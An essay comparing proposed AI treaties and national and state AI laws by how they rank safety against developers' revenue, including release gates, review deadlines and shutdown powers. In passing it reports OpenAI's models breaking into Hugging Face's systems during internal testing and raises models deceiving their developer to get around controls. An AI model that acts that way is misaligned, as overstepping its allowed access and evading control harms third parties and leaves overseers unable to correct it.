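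The agreement prohibits training any model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), requires approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and allows smaller runs to proceed freely. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the limit, to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these would let developers build stronger models within the limit.

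Companies could keep selling the models they already have, but they would lose the income they expect from better ones. That loss could be ruinous for a firm with computing commitments as large as Anthropic's. The halt would also limit their competition to other existing models, including those that anyone can download, because no newcomer could lawfully train a model to match theirs.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows how such an agreement might handle conflicts between safety and commerce. A 15-member executive council, with permanent seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would oversee a new agency. The council could authorize exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but only by a two-thirds vote and only in forms that the agency's director-general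 considers safe. A developer's financial loss would not be grounds for an exception.

The draft makes it easier to tighten the limits than to create exceptions. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general can change the training limits immediately, and the change lasts 30 days unless a majority of the council extends it. An application for a permitted training run succeeds if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. This could help developers, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes, and a country can only appeal against excessive delay. Applications to the Seabed Authority are also approved if its council misses the deadline, but the council cannot avoid this as easily.

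Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for the agreement they propose. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be far more risk than any other industry is allowed to impose on the public. If that estimate is roughly right, the companies' losses are small in comparison, as the earlier calculations showed.

The main objection to a halt is that it might not last. AI Futures Project thinks even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade, according to passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. The race would then resume, perhaps between more hostile governments. A longer halt would also give a secret project more time to succeed. These fears are reasonable, but they count against any long agreement, including AI Futures Project's own.

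### Slowing down while sales continue

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its alternative, *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, and puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance had read the group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*.

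The two governments would first locate nearly all AI chips and pause the training of new models. The blog post *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that companies could still use their existing models for products and customer service during the pause. Training would then resume under a limit on model capabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, describes both countries raising this limit together. Private companies would still train the models and use them for business. In the mid-2030s they would stop at the level of top human experts and spend years making more powerful systems safe.

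Developers would also have to publish nearly all their research, so competitors could copy their methods and catch up. Conversations with customers would stay private. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accepts that the slowdown and the publication rule would "dramatically cut AI company profits" in the short run, but argues that profits would be higher later because without the plan everyone would probably be dead.

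Krier, who works for an AI company, objects that forced publication weakens property rights and removes the reason to invent better algorithms. The group replies that it intends this, because nobody can withdraw an algorithm once others know it. Both are right about the effect, but they disagree about whether slower invention is a loss. The answer depends on how dangerous one thinks the next inventions would be.

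Each government would regulate its own companies, so the difficult conflicts would arise between governments. In the scenario's example from 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. Such models would be worth a lot of money but would undermine safety tests done before release. Chinese regulators think the work is acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban in both countries.

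*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that this is not a procedure. Countries sign agreements to settle disputes by something other than raw power, and the essay gives the World Trade Organization as an example. Under Plan A, the last resort would be to destroy computing power. New American data centers would be in places such as Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where each side could destroy the other's if the deal collapsed. In the discussion below the essay, the critic adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous enough to justify destroying computing power.

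One of the plan's authors replies that the group would welcome a better procedure and that even an unstructured deal would be better than the current situation. The World Trade Organization is also a less reassuring model than it sounds, because the United States has blocked appointments to its appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

It would help if the treaty banned new training methods by default until regulators in both countries approved them. This rule would have settled the 2031 dispute without a telephone call. Each government could abuse its veto to hold back the other's companies for commercial reasons, but publishing the evidence would make such abuse easier to expose, and a veto that delays a product does less damage than a threat to destroy data centers.

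80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the plan's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow them too. One of his first steps is a limit on the share of computing power that companies may spend on research. American developers would bear the commercial loss alone at first, which would make their opposition even stronger.

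### What governments have agreed

Governments have agreed to much less than any of these proposals. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces how their joint statements changed. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the G7 group of wealthy democracies wrote a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that covered testing for biological threats, cybersecurity and the danger of models that copy themselves. Britain held an AI Safety Summit the same year. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments said they would work to identify levels of risk that would be severe without safeguards, and sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies.

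The Paris AI summit in February 2025 concentrated on economic opportunity. US Vice President JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech there, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. In June the G7 issued its Statement on AI for Prosperity, which doesn't contain the word "safety". The main problems it described were the strain on power grids and the risk that some people and countries would miss out on the technology. An annex set out how to help small businesses adopt AI.

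The Trump administration's hostility to regulation explains part of the change, but Kraus shows that it began earlier. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models, although it had proposed covering them 18 months earlier. In the meantime the French developer Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". The French government presented a version of this argument, which concerned one company's viability, as a national interest in an international negotiation.

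Counting words in a communiqué is a crude way to measure priorities, and a statement about prosperity will mention prosperity often. None of the earlier texts ranked safety above revenue either. The 2023 code asked developers to test their models but let them decide what to do with the results. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, does legally bind the countries that ratify it. During the negotiations, the United States sought exemptions for private companies. The final text lets each country choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to companies or address the risks from their AI by other means.

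The international texts of early 2026 remained cautious. In February, India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi. Dozens of governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in favor of secure and trustworthy AI, supported only by voluntary measures. The same month, the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI, over American opposition. The panel will assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, but its mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy. It could give governments the shared account of the danger that Belfield's agency would need, but they would still have to decide how much commercial loss to accept to avoid that danger.

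## How AI laws rank safety and commerce

Legislators in Europe, the United States and Asia have begun to decide separately how much commercial loss they will accept for the sake of safety, a decision governments have avoided making jointly. They seldom state the ranking explicitly. Most AI laws open with a clause that names safety and innovation side by side, so readers have to infer the ranking from developers' obligations, the exemptions, and the defenses available to companies.

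### The EU's AI Act

The purpose clause of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 1*, gives the Act's aims as making the EU's internal market work better, encouraging the use of trustworthy AI and supporting innovation, while "ensuring a high level of protection" for people's health, safety and rights. A judge could read protection as a condition that the other aims must meet. But unlike the recital in the EU's pesticide law, the clause doesn't expressly put health first, and it wouldn't settle whether a company may sell a particular product.

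The Act's duties depend on the kind of AI. Article 5 bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and a company can't defend a banned product by pointing to its revenue. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, added a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to its recitals, the ban also covers general image generators that predictably produce such images, but only if they lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A developer could therefore argue that an expensive filter was unreasonable for its product, although under the recitals safeguards should also match the state of the art.

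High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or control the safety of machines. Under Article 9, their developers must eliminate or reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" and must judge the remaining risk acceptable. This resembles the feasibility limit in American workplace law but is stricter on paper, because American courts also consider what an industry can afford. If a European developer could fix a fault only at ruinous cost, the word "technically" would not excuse it from doing so. It could instead try to rely on another part of the article, which limits the article's scope to risks that a developer can "reasonably" reduce through design or information. For most high-risk uses, the developer checks its own compliance, though national authorities can later order an unsafe system off the market.

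Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risk if their training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Their developers must assess and mitigate that risk, but the article doesn't specify how much risk may remain, and it doesn't mention cost. Commercial arguments are more likely to matter when the Commission tries to restrict or withdraw a model, which it may do where "necessary and appropriate". In the mercury case, American judges read almost the same phrase as requiring regulators to consider cost. European judges would probably reach a similar result because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

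The Act openly protects commercial viability in one place, its rules on penalties, which require governments to take account of small firms' interests and "economic viability". This reduces what a small firm pays for breaking the rules, but the firm must still follow them.

### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025, fills part of the gap in Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that hasn't signed must show the Commission by other means that it meets its duties.

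A company that signs must decide in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. It considers at least four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each one it normally defines tiers of risk based on what a model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a known pathogen. The tiers must be measurable, and the current model must not have reached at least one of them. The company then tests the model, applies its criteria with a safety margin for errors in the tests or safeguards, and decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.

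Under the Code, a developer that finds a model's risk unacceptable must not proceed. It must add safeguards and assess the model again, restrict the model, or keep it off the market, even if this delays the launch. But the developer both sets the standard for acceptable risk and judges whether the model meets it. Two companies could follow the Code and still reach opposite results for equally dangerous models because one had set its risk tiers higher.

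The developer's judgment isn't final, because the Commission receives a report on each model and can challenge the company's criteria. But the original Act also let the Commission strengthen a code of practice by approving it and giving it general validity throughout the EU. The EU deleted that power in the Omnibus, on the ground that such codes have "limited legal effect" and don't need formal approval. A developer that rejects the Code's stopping rule can therefore remain outside the Code.

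### Postponing the high-risk rules

The Omnibus kept the timetable for general-purpose models but postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Rules for uses such as hiring and lending were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and will now apply from December 2, 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

The case for the delay is mainly practical. The bodies writing the technical standards had fallen behind, and several governments hadn't set up the authorities that would supervise companies. A developer would have had to guess what counted as compliance, pay for documents and tests on that basis, and perhaps pay again once the standards appeared. According to the recitals, the extra "implementation costs" were too high to justify keeping the original date. Small firms would have suffered most because they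 can't afford a legal department to interpret an unfinished rule. The spending would also have done little for safety, since the guesses might have been wrong.

Critics reply that many of the duties didn't depend on the missing standards. A bank can keep records of an AI system's decisions and assign someone to check them without waiting for the standards. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about postponing core protections in such a fast-changing field and suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. The public also bears the consequences of a delay that officials and standards bodies caused. If a faulty system rejects a job applicant in 2027, she will have fewer rights than the Act had promised.

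The delay also exempts some products for much longer than 16 months. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it may keep selling the same type and model afterward without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This matters more for a machine with a fixed design than for software that developers revise every few months. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The postponement still gives companies a reason to launch systems before the new date and avoid significant design changes afterward.

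The Commission had proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and the member states chose the fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but mean the duties won't start sooner if the standards are ready early. On balance, the argument for delay is convincing for duties that need a technical standard and weak for the rest. The European Union maintains that the changes don't reduce the level of protection. That is mostly true of the written requirements, but people don't benefit from those until companies have to follow them.

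Other changes in the Omnibus show how a legislature can ease a commercial burden with less loss of protection. The Omnibus lets the Commission waive a duty for a product if another EU law already gives equivalent protection. It also moves machinery out of the Act's main regime and requires the Commission to write matching safety rules into machinery law by August 2028. Both changes save companies from proving the same thing twice. Whether they preserve safety depends on how strictly the Commission interprets "equivalent".

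### Federal policy in the United States

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety, which leaves the president's policy and the states' laws in conflict. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework to preserve American dominance in AI. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too onerous. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with those laws.

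The order gives priority to staying ahead of other countries. In practice it also protects developers' profits, because a state rule that slows a release sets the country back and costs the developer money. But a president can't repeal a state law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that the state laws stay in force until Congress or the courts act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 2026 members of Congress still hadn't agreed on whether a federal law should override state laws, and that one bill under revision would override only weaker ones.

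In September 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement that focuses on measures such as internal and external safety audits. The accord leaves open the possibility of later regulation, though Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

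The accord creates no legal ranking of safety and commerce. If an auditor warned that a model was dangerous and the company released it anyway, nobody could sue the company for breaking the accord. Signing may still make a difference inside a company, because a safety team can remind its chief executive of a public promise. An external auditor could also produce evidence that a future regulator would want. These benefits are modest and depend on how much access the auditor gets and whether anyone outside the company reads the findings.

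### California's disclosure law

California was the first state to pass a safety law specifically for frontier AI, SB 53. The legislature's findings, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), call for "targeted interventions" that balance the technology's benefits against its risks. The law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to describe what they do, but does not require them to balance benefits against risks.

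A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks and considers them when deciding whether to deploy a model. With each new model, it must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades human control.

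A committee of the California State Assembly noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. A company could therefore comply by publishing a weak framework. But the law also requires the company to follow its framework, which gives it more force than a duty to publish alone. If OpenAI promises in its framework to withhold any model above a certain level of danger, it breaks California law by releasing one.

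This arrangement rewards vague promises, because the more precisely a company commits itself to sacrificing sales, the more easily the attorney general can prove a violation. The law also lets a company weaken a promise that has become expensive, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, although the publicity may deter it.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. The attorney general can ask a court for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $1 million every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026.

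A developer can't avoid these duties by arguing that they cost too much. It may remove trade secrets from published documents, and it may defend an inaccurate statement that it made reasonably and in good faith. The act also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. Investors' losses don't count towards the $1 billion of damage that can qualify an accident as a catastrophe, because the act excludes any fall in the value of shares.

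### What New York removed

New York's legislature went much further at first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk ...". The state attorney general could seek a court order and penalties. Michael Atleson, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, called such duties "fundamentally different" from describing risks.

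Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. In March 2026 she signed a replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which closely follows California's law and drops the ban on dangerous releases. The new text takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | New York, as passed in 2025 | New York, as amended in 2026 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
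| Harm the law addresses | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of damage | Same as New York's amended law |
| Test for a large developer | Over $100m spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500m of revenue in the previous year | Same as New York's amended law |
| Maximum penalty | $10m, then $30m for later violations | $1m, then $3m | $1m per violation |
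| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |

Even the original ban wasn't a safety floor. The bill didn't define "unreasonable", and American courts often decide whether a risk is reasonable by comparing it with the cost of avoiding it. In the earlier example, a 90-day delay cost the developer and its users more than the harm it avoided, so the developer would have had a good argument that releasing the model immediately was reasonable. The ban would have been most useful against releases whose risks clearly outweighed the cost of avoiding them.

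It would still have made a large difference, because a judge could have stopped such a release and the developer would have had to defend its reasoning with evidence. The amended act bars a large developer from deploying a model in New York only if the developer has not filed a statement about its ownership and contacts or has not paid its share of the regulator's costs.

Cooley attributes most of the changes to aligning New York with California. Uniform rules are valuable because a developer that writes one framework for both states saves money without making anyone less safe. But the states could also have made their laws uniform by strengthening California's. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would also have barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk. He then promoted SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of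 Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators in both states had voted for a rule that could stop a profitable release, and in both states the governor kept it from becoming a lasting part of the law.

### Why a revenue threshold misses some developers

California and New York apply their full rules only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to California's findings, the legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The computing threshold already does this, since few small companies can afford that much training. The revenue test adds an exemption for companies at the frontier that haven't yet sold much.

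If SB 53 had applied in 2025, Anthropic would not have counted as a large frontier developer because its 2024 revenue was $0.39 billion, although it was already one of the leading companies. A laboratory that raised billions from investors and trained a very powerful model before launching a product would also fall outside the definition. Revenue indicates how easily a company can pay for compliance, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the company's model is.

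Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in both acts name only large frontier developers, so the attorney general couldn't use them against a smaller one that ignored these duties.

New York's original test was better suited to the purpose because it was based on what a company had spent on computing, so it would have covered a well-funded laboratory with no sales. It also covered some models that developers make by "distillation" (training a cheaper model on the output of a stronger one), but the amended act dropped that provision. A legislature worried about a poor but dangerous developer could cover everyone above the computing threshold and reduce the fees for those with little income. California's Department of Technology has to recommend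 updates to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but the act directs it to aim the strictest category at "well-resourced" companies.

### Illinois adds an auditor

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which largely copies the other two laws but also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later.

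New York's RAISE Act required outside audits when it was first introduced, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's expert working group had also recommended audits, arguing that independent assessment was essential to "align commercial incentives with public welfare".

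Outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has followed its framework, which is the worst practical weakness of SB 53, and an audit addresses it. An auditor with access to internal records could find that staff had skipped a promised test to meet a launch date. But the auditor checks compliance with the framework, so a company that had promised little would receive a clean report. The developer also selects and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and accounting scandals show that it can be serious, but few people think companies should therefore publish unaudited accounts.

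Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws set a national standard in practice because developers deploy their models throughout the country. If so, the strictest state determines how much scrutiny developers face everywhere. None of the three laws prohibits a company from releasing a model on the grounds that it is too dangerous.

### China, Japan and South Korea

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, are the clearest example of a purpose clause that doesn't match the duties that follow it. Article 3 commits the state to giving development and security equal emphasis. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, and officials use it for both political stability and protecting people from accidents. On its own, this clause would make commercial development one factor among several.

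The rule applied in practice is much stricter. Before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes most public chatbots, it must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Under technical guidance issued in 2024, companies should test a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers should be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The 5% limit keeps the product useful by preventing a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

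China therefore requires approval before release, and a popular, profitable service can fail to get it. But most of the tests concern matters such as political content, discrimination and privacy, so a model could do well on them and still be good at planning cyberattacks. The rules also exempt research and services that aren't offered to the public in China. China's example shows that a government can make developers wait for permission without destroying its AI industry, but it offers little evidence about how to test for catastrophic risks.

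Japan chose to promote AI through its 2025 AI act, which aims to improve people's lives and develop the economy through AI research and use. The act places the prime minister at the head of a strategy office and requires companies to try to cooperate with government policy. If a system violates people's rights, officials can investigate and offer guidance, but the act imposes no fines and gives no one the power to block a release. Japan's laws on privacy, copyright and product safety also apply, so a harmful product may still be illegal.

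South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, combines industrial support with binding duties. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk, so the ministry would have to argue that a developer's precautions were inadequate before it could order any change.

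### Which laws could stop a profitable release

The table places each law on the scale from a strict ban to a voluntary promise.

| Law | How it ranks safety | Could it stop a profitable release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on certain practices | Excludes cost, though some safeguards need only be reasonable | Yes |
| EU duties on high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Close to a feasibility limit, without an express test of what the industry can afford | Yes |
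| EU duties on models with systemic risk | Requires mitigation but leaves the acceptable level mainly to the developer | Yes, if the Commission acts |
| China's rules on generative AI | Equal emphasis in words, a release gate in practice | Yes, mainly because of content |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Requires developers to manage risk, with no fixed limit | Possibly, through an order to correct a violation |
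| California, New York and Illinois | Disclosure, plus a duty to follow the developer's own framework | Only if the developer has promised to stop |
| Japan's AI act | Promotion, with official guidance | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary promises | No |

The developer in the earlier example, whose model helps testers make a pathogen, might release it anyway to avoid losing $4 billion in sales. In California it would owe at most $1 million for breaking a promise in its framework, or nothing if it had made no such promise and had described the model's risks honestly. From 2028, an Illinois auditor might record the breach. A company that compared only the fines with the sales would release the model, although lawsuits, angry customers and resigning staff could cost it far more.

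The EU's fines are much larger, at up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company of Anthropic's size, the limit in 2027 would be over $1 billion, based on its 2026 revenue. That is still well below $4 billion, so the Commission's power to withdraw the model is the more important threat. But withdrawal would come after the release, and it couldn't recover copies people had already downloaded.

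Disclosure may still change some decisions, because a manager who knows that outsiders will read the risk assessment has a reason to fix an embarrassing flaw first. There is little evidence yet about how often this happens. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish annual summaries of reported incidents from 2027, but companies have to report only a narrow range of events. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, with no reported deaths or injuries. OpenAI would probably have to report the incident only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, and its lawyers could dispute that. The summaries could therefore omit one of the most alarming events of the year.

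## Who may stop a release, and what happens when time runs out

In California, New York and Illinois, developers decide for themselves when to release a model. The European Commission's strongest power, withdrawal, takes effect only once a model is on sale. A release gate applies earlier, because the developer must wait for a review before deploying. The review procedure largely determines how much weight revenue gets, even if the law that creates the gate doesn't mention revenue.

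Suppose two countries each give officials 30 days to review a new model. On day 25, a test suggests that the model could help someone make a pathogen, and the testers need three more weeks to find out whether it can. In the first country, the developer may release the model on day 31 if officials haven't answered. In the second, the developer has to wait for an answer. The two laws differ by a single clause, which determines whether the launch date takes priority over an unresolved danger.

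### The steps of a review

A drafter first has to define which models need a review. Computing power is the usual measure, sometimes combined with the developer's revenue or spending. The law also has to say what triggers a review. A company can do harm with a model it has never released, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, so the obvious trigger, public release, would miss some cases. Developers also update their models often, so they need to know which updates require a new review.

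Reviewers need access to the model itself and enough computing power to test it, because if they receive only the developer's report, they can check its reasoning but not its results. The law may let reviewers only advise the developer, or it may let an official act on their findings by imposing conditions or refusing the release.

The last two steps are the time limit and the default, which is what happens if officials miss the limit. The United States has used two defaults for new drugs, first allowing sales and later blocking them. Under a 1938 act, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was weak but couldn't prove that the drug was harmful. She kept it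 off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. Congress changed the default in 1962, and since then a new drug has stayed off the market until the FDA approves it.

### Review without a veto

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, gives the government no power to block a model's release. It expressly rules out treating its framework for government review before release as authority for compulsory licenses, preclearance or permits. ML Strategies, a consulting firm, identifies the order as Executive Order 14409 and describes the framework as voluntary. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

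Where testing before release is voluntary, a developer that declines it breaks no rule, and one that takes part can release its model whatever the testers find. Early access still has some value. If a model is good at breaking into hospital networks, officials who learn this a month before release can warn hospitals to fix the weaknesses it exploits.

On the same day, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law that would make the review compulsory. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

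Publishing the government's recommendation could constrain developers. If a company released a model against a published recommendation and the model then caused a disaster, the company would have a very hard time defending itself in court. OpenAI accepts that developers should remain liable for severe harm. It also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that haven't had a recognized safety evaluation, so a developer that avoided evaluation would lose some government customers.

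The default undoes much of this, because the developer may deploy without penalty if CAISI misses its deadline, whether for lack of staff or equipment or for other reasons. CAISI may then have no findings for the developer to publish, in which case the developer avoids the publicity as well as the delay.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that borrows OpenAI's title, concludes that such a gate is only as effective as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. In 2026, CAISI lost two directors and had far less money than its British counterpart, which suggests that it would often fail to keep up.

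OpenAI sees the problem and asks Congress to fund CAISI permanently, let it hire quickly at competitive pay and give it access to classified computing facilities. The compulsory reviews would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise, but the blueprint doesn't specify who would decide that. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had working test methods, the state laws would stop applying before anything replaced them. Some of those methods don't exist yet. For example, there is no agreed way to measure how close a model is to escaping human control.

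Anthropic published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's. By Khan's account, it proposes testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block the deployment of a model that failed the tests or reverse a deployment that had already happened. Anthropic would face the same delays, so the proposal is some evidence that its worries are sincere, although a demanding testing requirement would probably be harder on its smaller rivals. A power to reverse a deployment would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

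### Gates before Congress

An earlier bill, U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have created a federal office to review models for national security risks and prohibited the deployment of risky ones, but it lapsed without passing.

The nearest current equivalent is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on November 10, 2026. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack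 the capacity and security clearances to replace such a review. His argument is persuasive for weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying, so the bill gives officials much more power than OpenAI's blueprint does. But under both, the developer may release the model if the government doesn't finish in time.

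This default could hurt developers too, because the deadline encourages hasty refusals as well as hasty approvals. An NSA reviewer with an unexplained result on day 58 knows that the model will go on sale two days later unless she acts. She may recommend a sweeping restriction that further tests would have shown to be unnecessary, much as Kelsey used the paperwork to gain time.

Senators have been negotiating a bill of their own. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. As reported, developers would not need permission to release a model, so a release would probably go ahead unless officials acted to block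 it. The negotiators include John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible, so the draft has stronger backing than most. In mid-September no text had been published, and the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the tests and how much power the government should have.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would reverse the default. It would pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A developer in a hurry would then want the agency open and fully staffed as soon as possible, whereas under OpenAI's blueprint it gains from an understaffed agency. The bill's weakness is its breadth, because its criteria for superintelligence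 include the ability to accelerate AI research, and OpenAI's blueprint already reports early signs of that in today's systems.

### Orders to stop a model already in use

Two other House bills would let developers release models without permission and give officials power to intervene afterward. Both came a few days after the Hugging Face breach.

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) explains that companies would report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The act would cover systems that took more than $100 million in computing to train. An operator that offers such a system to others would be covered only if it earned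 at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

That revenue test is a serious flaw in a safety law. A new system has no sales from the previous year, so unless the department treated it as a continuation of an older product, the shutdown power wouldn't apply during the months when people knew least about the system. The act would probably also have missed the breach that prompted it, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems a company hasn't offered to outsiders.

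The fine for defying an emergency order is up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $122 million a day in the first nine months of 2026. A company of that size with one dominant product would lose more by shutting it down than by paying the fine, so compliance would depend on a judge or on the company's fear for its reputation.

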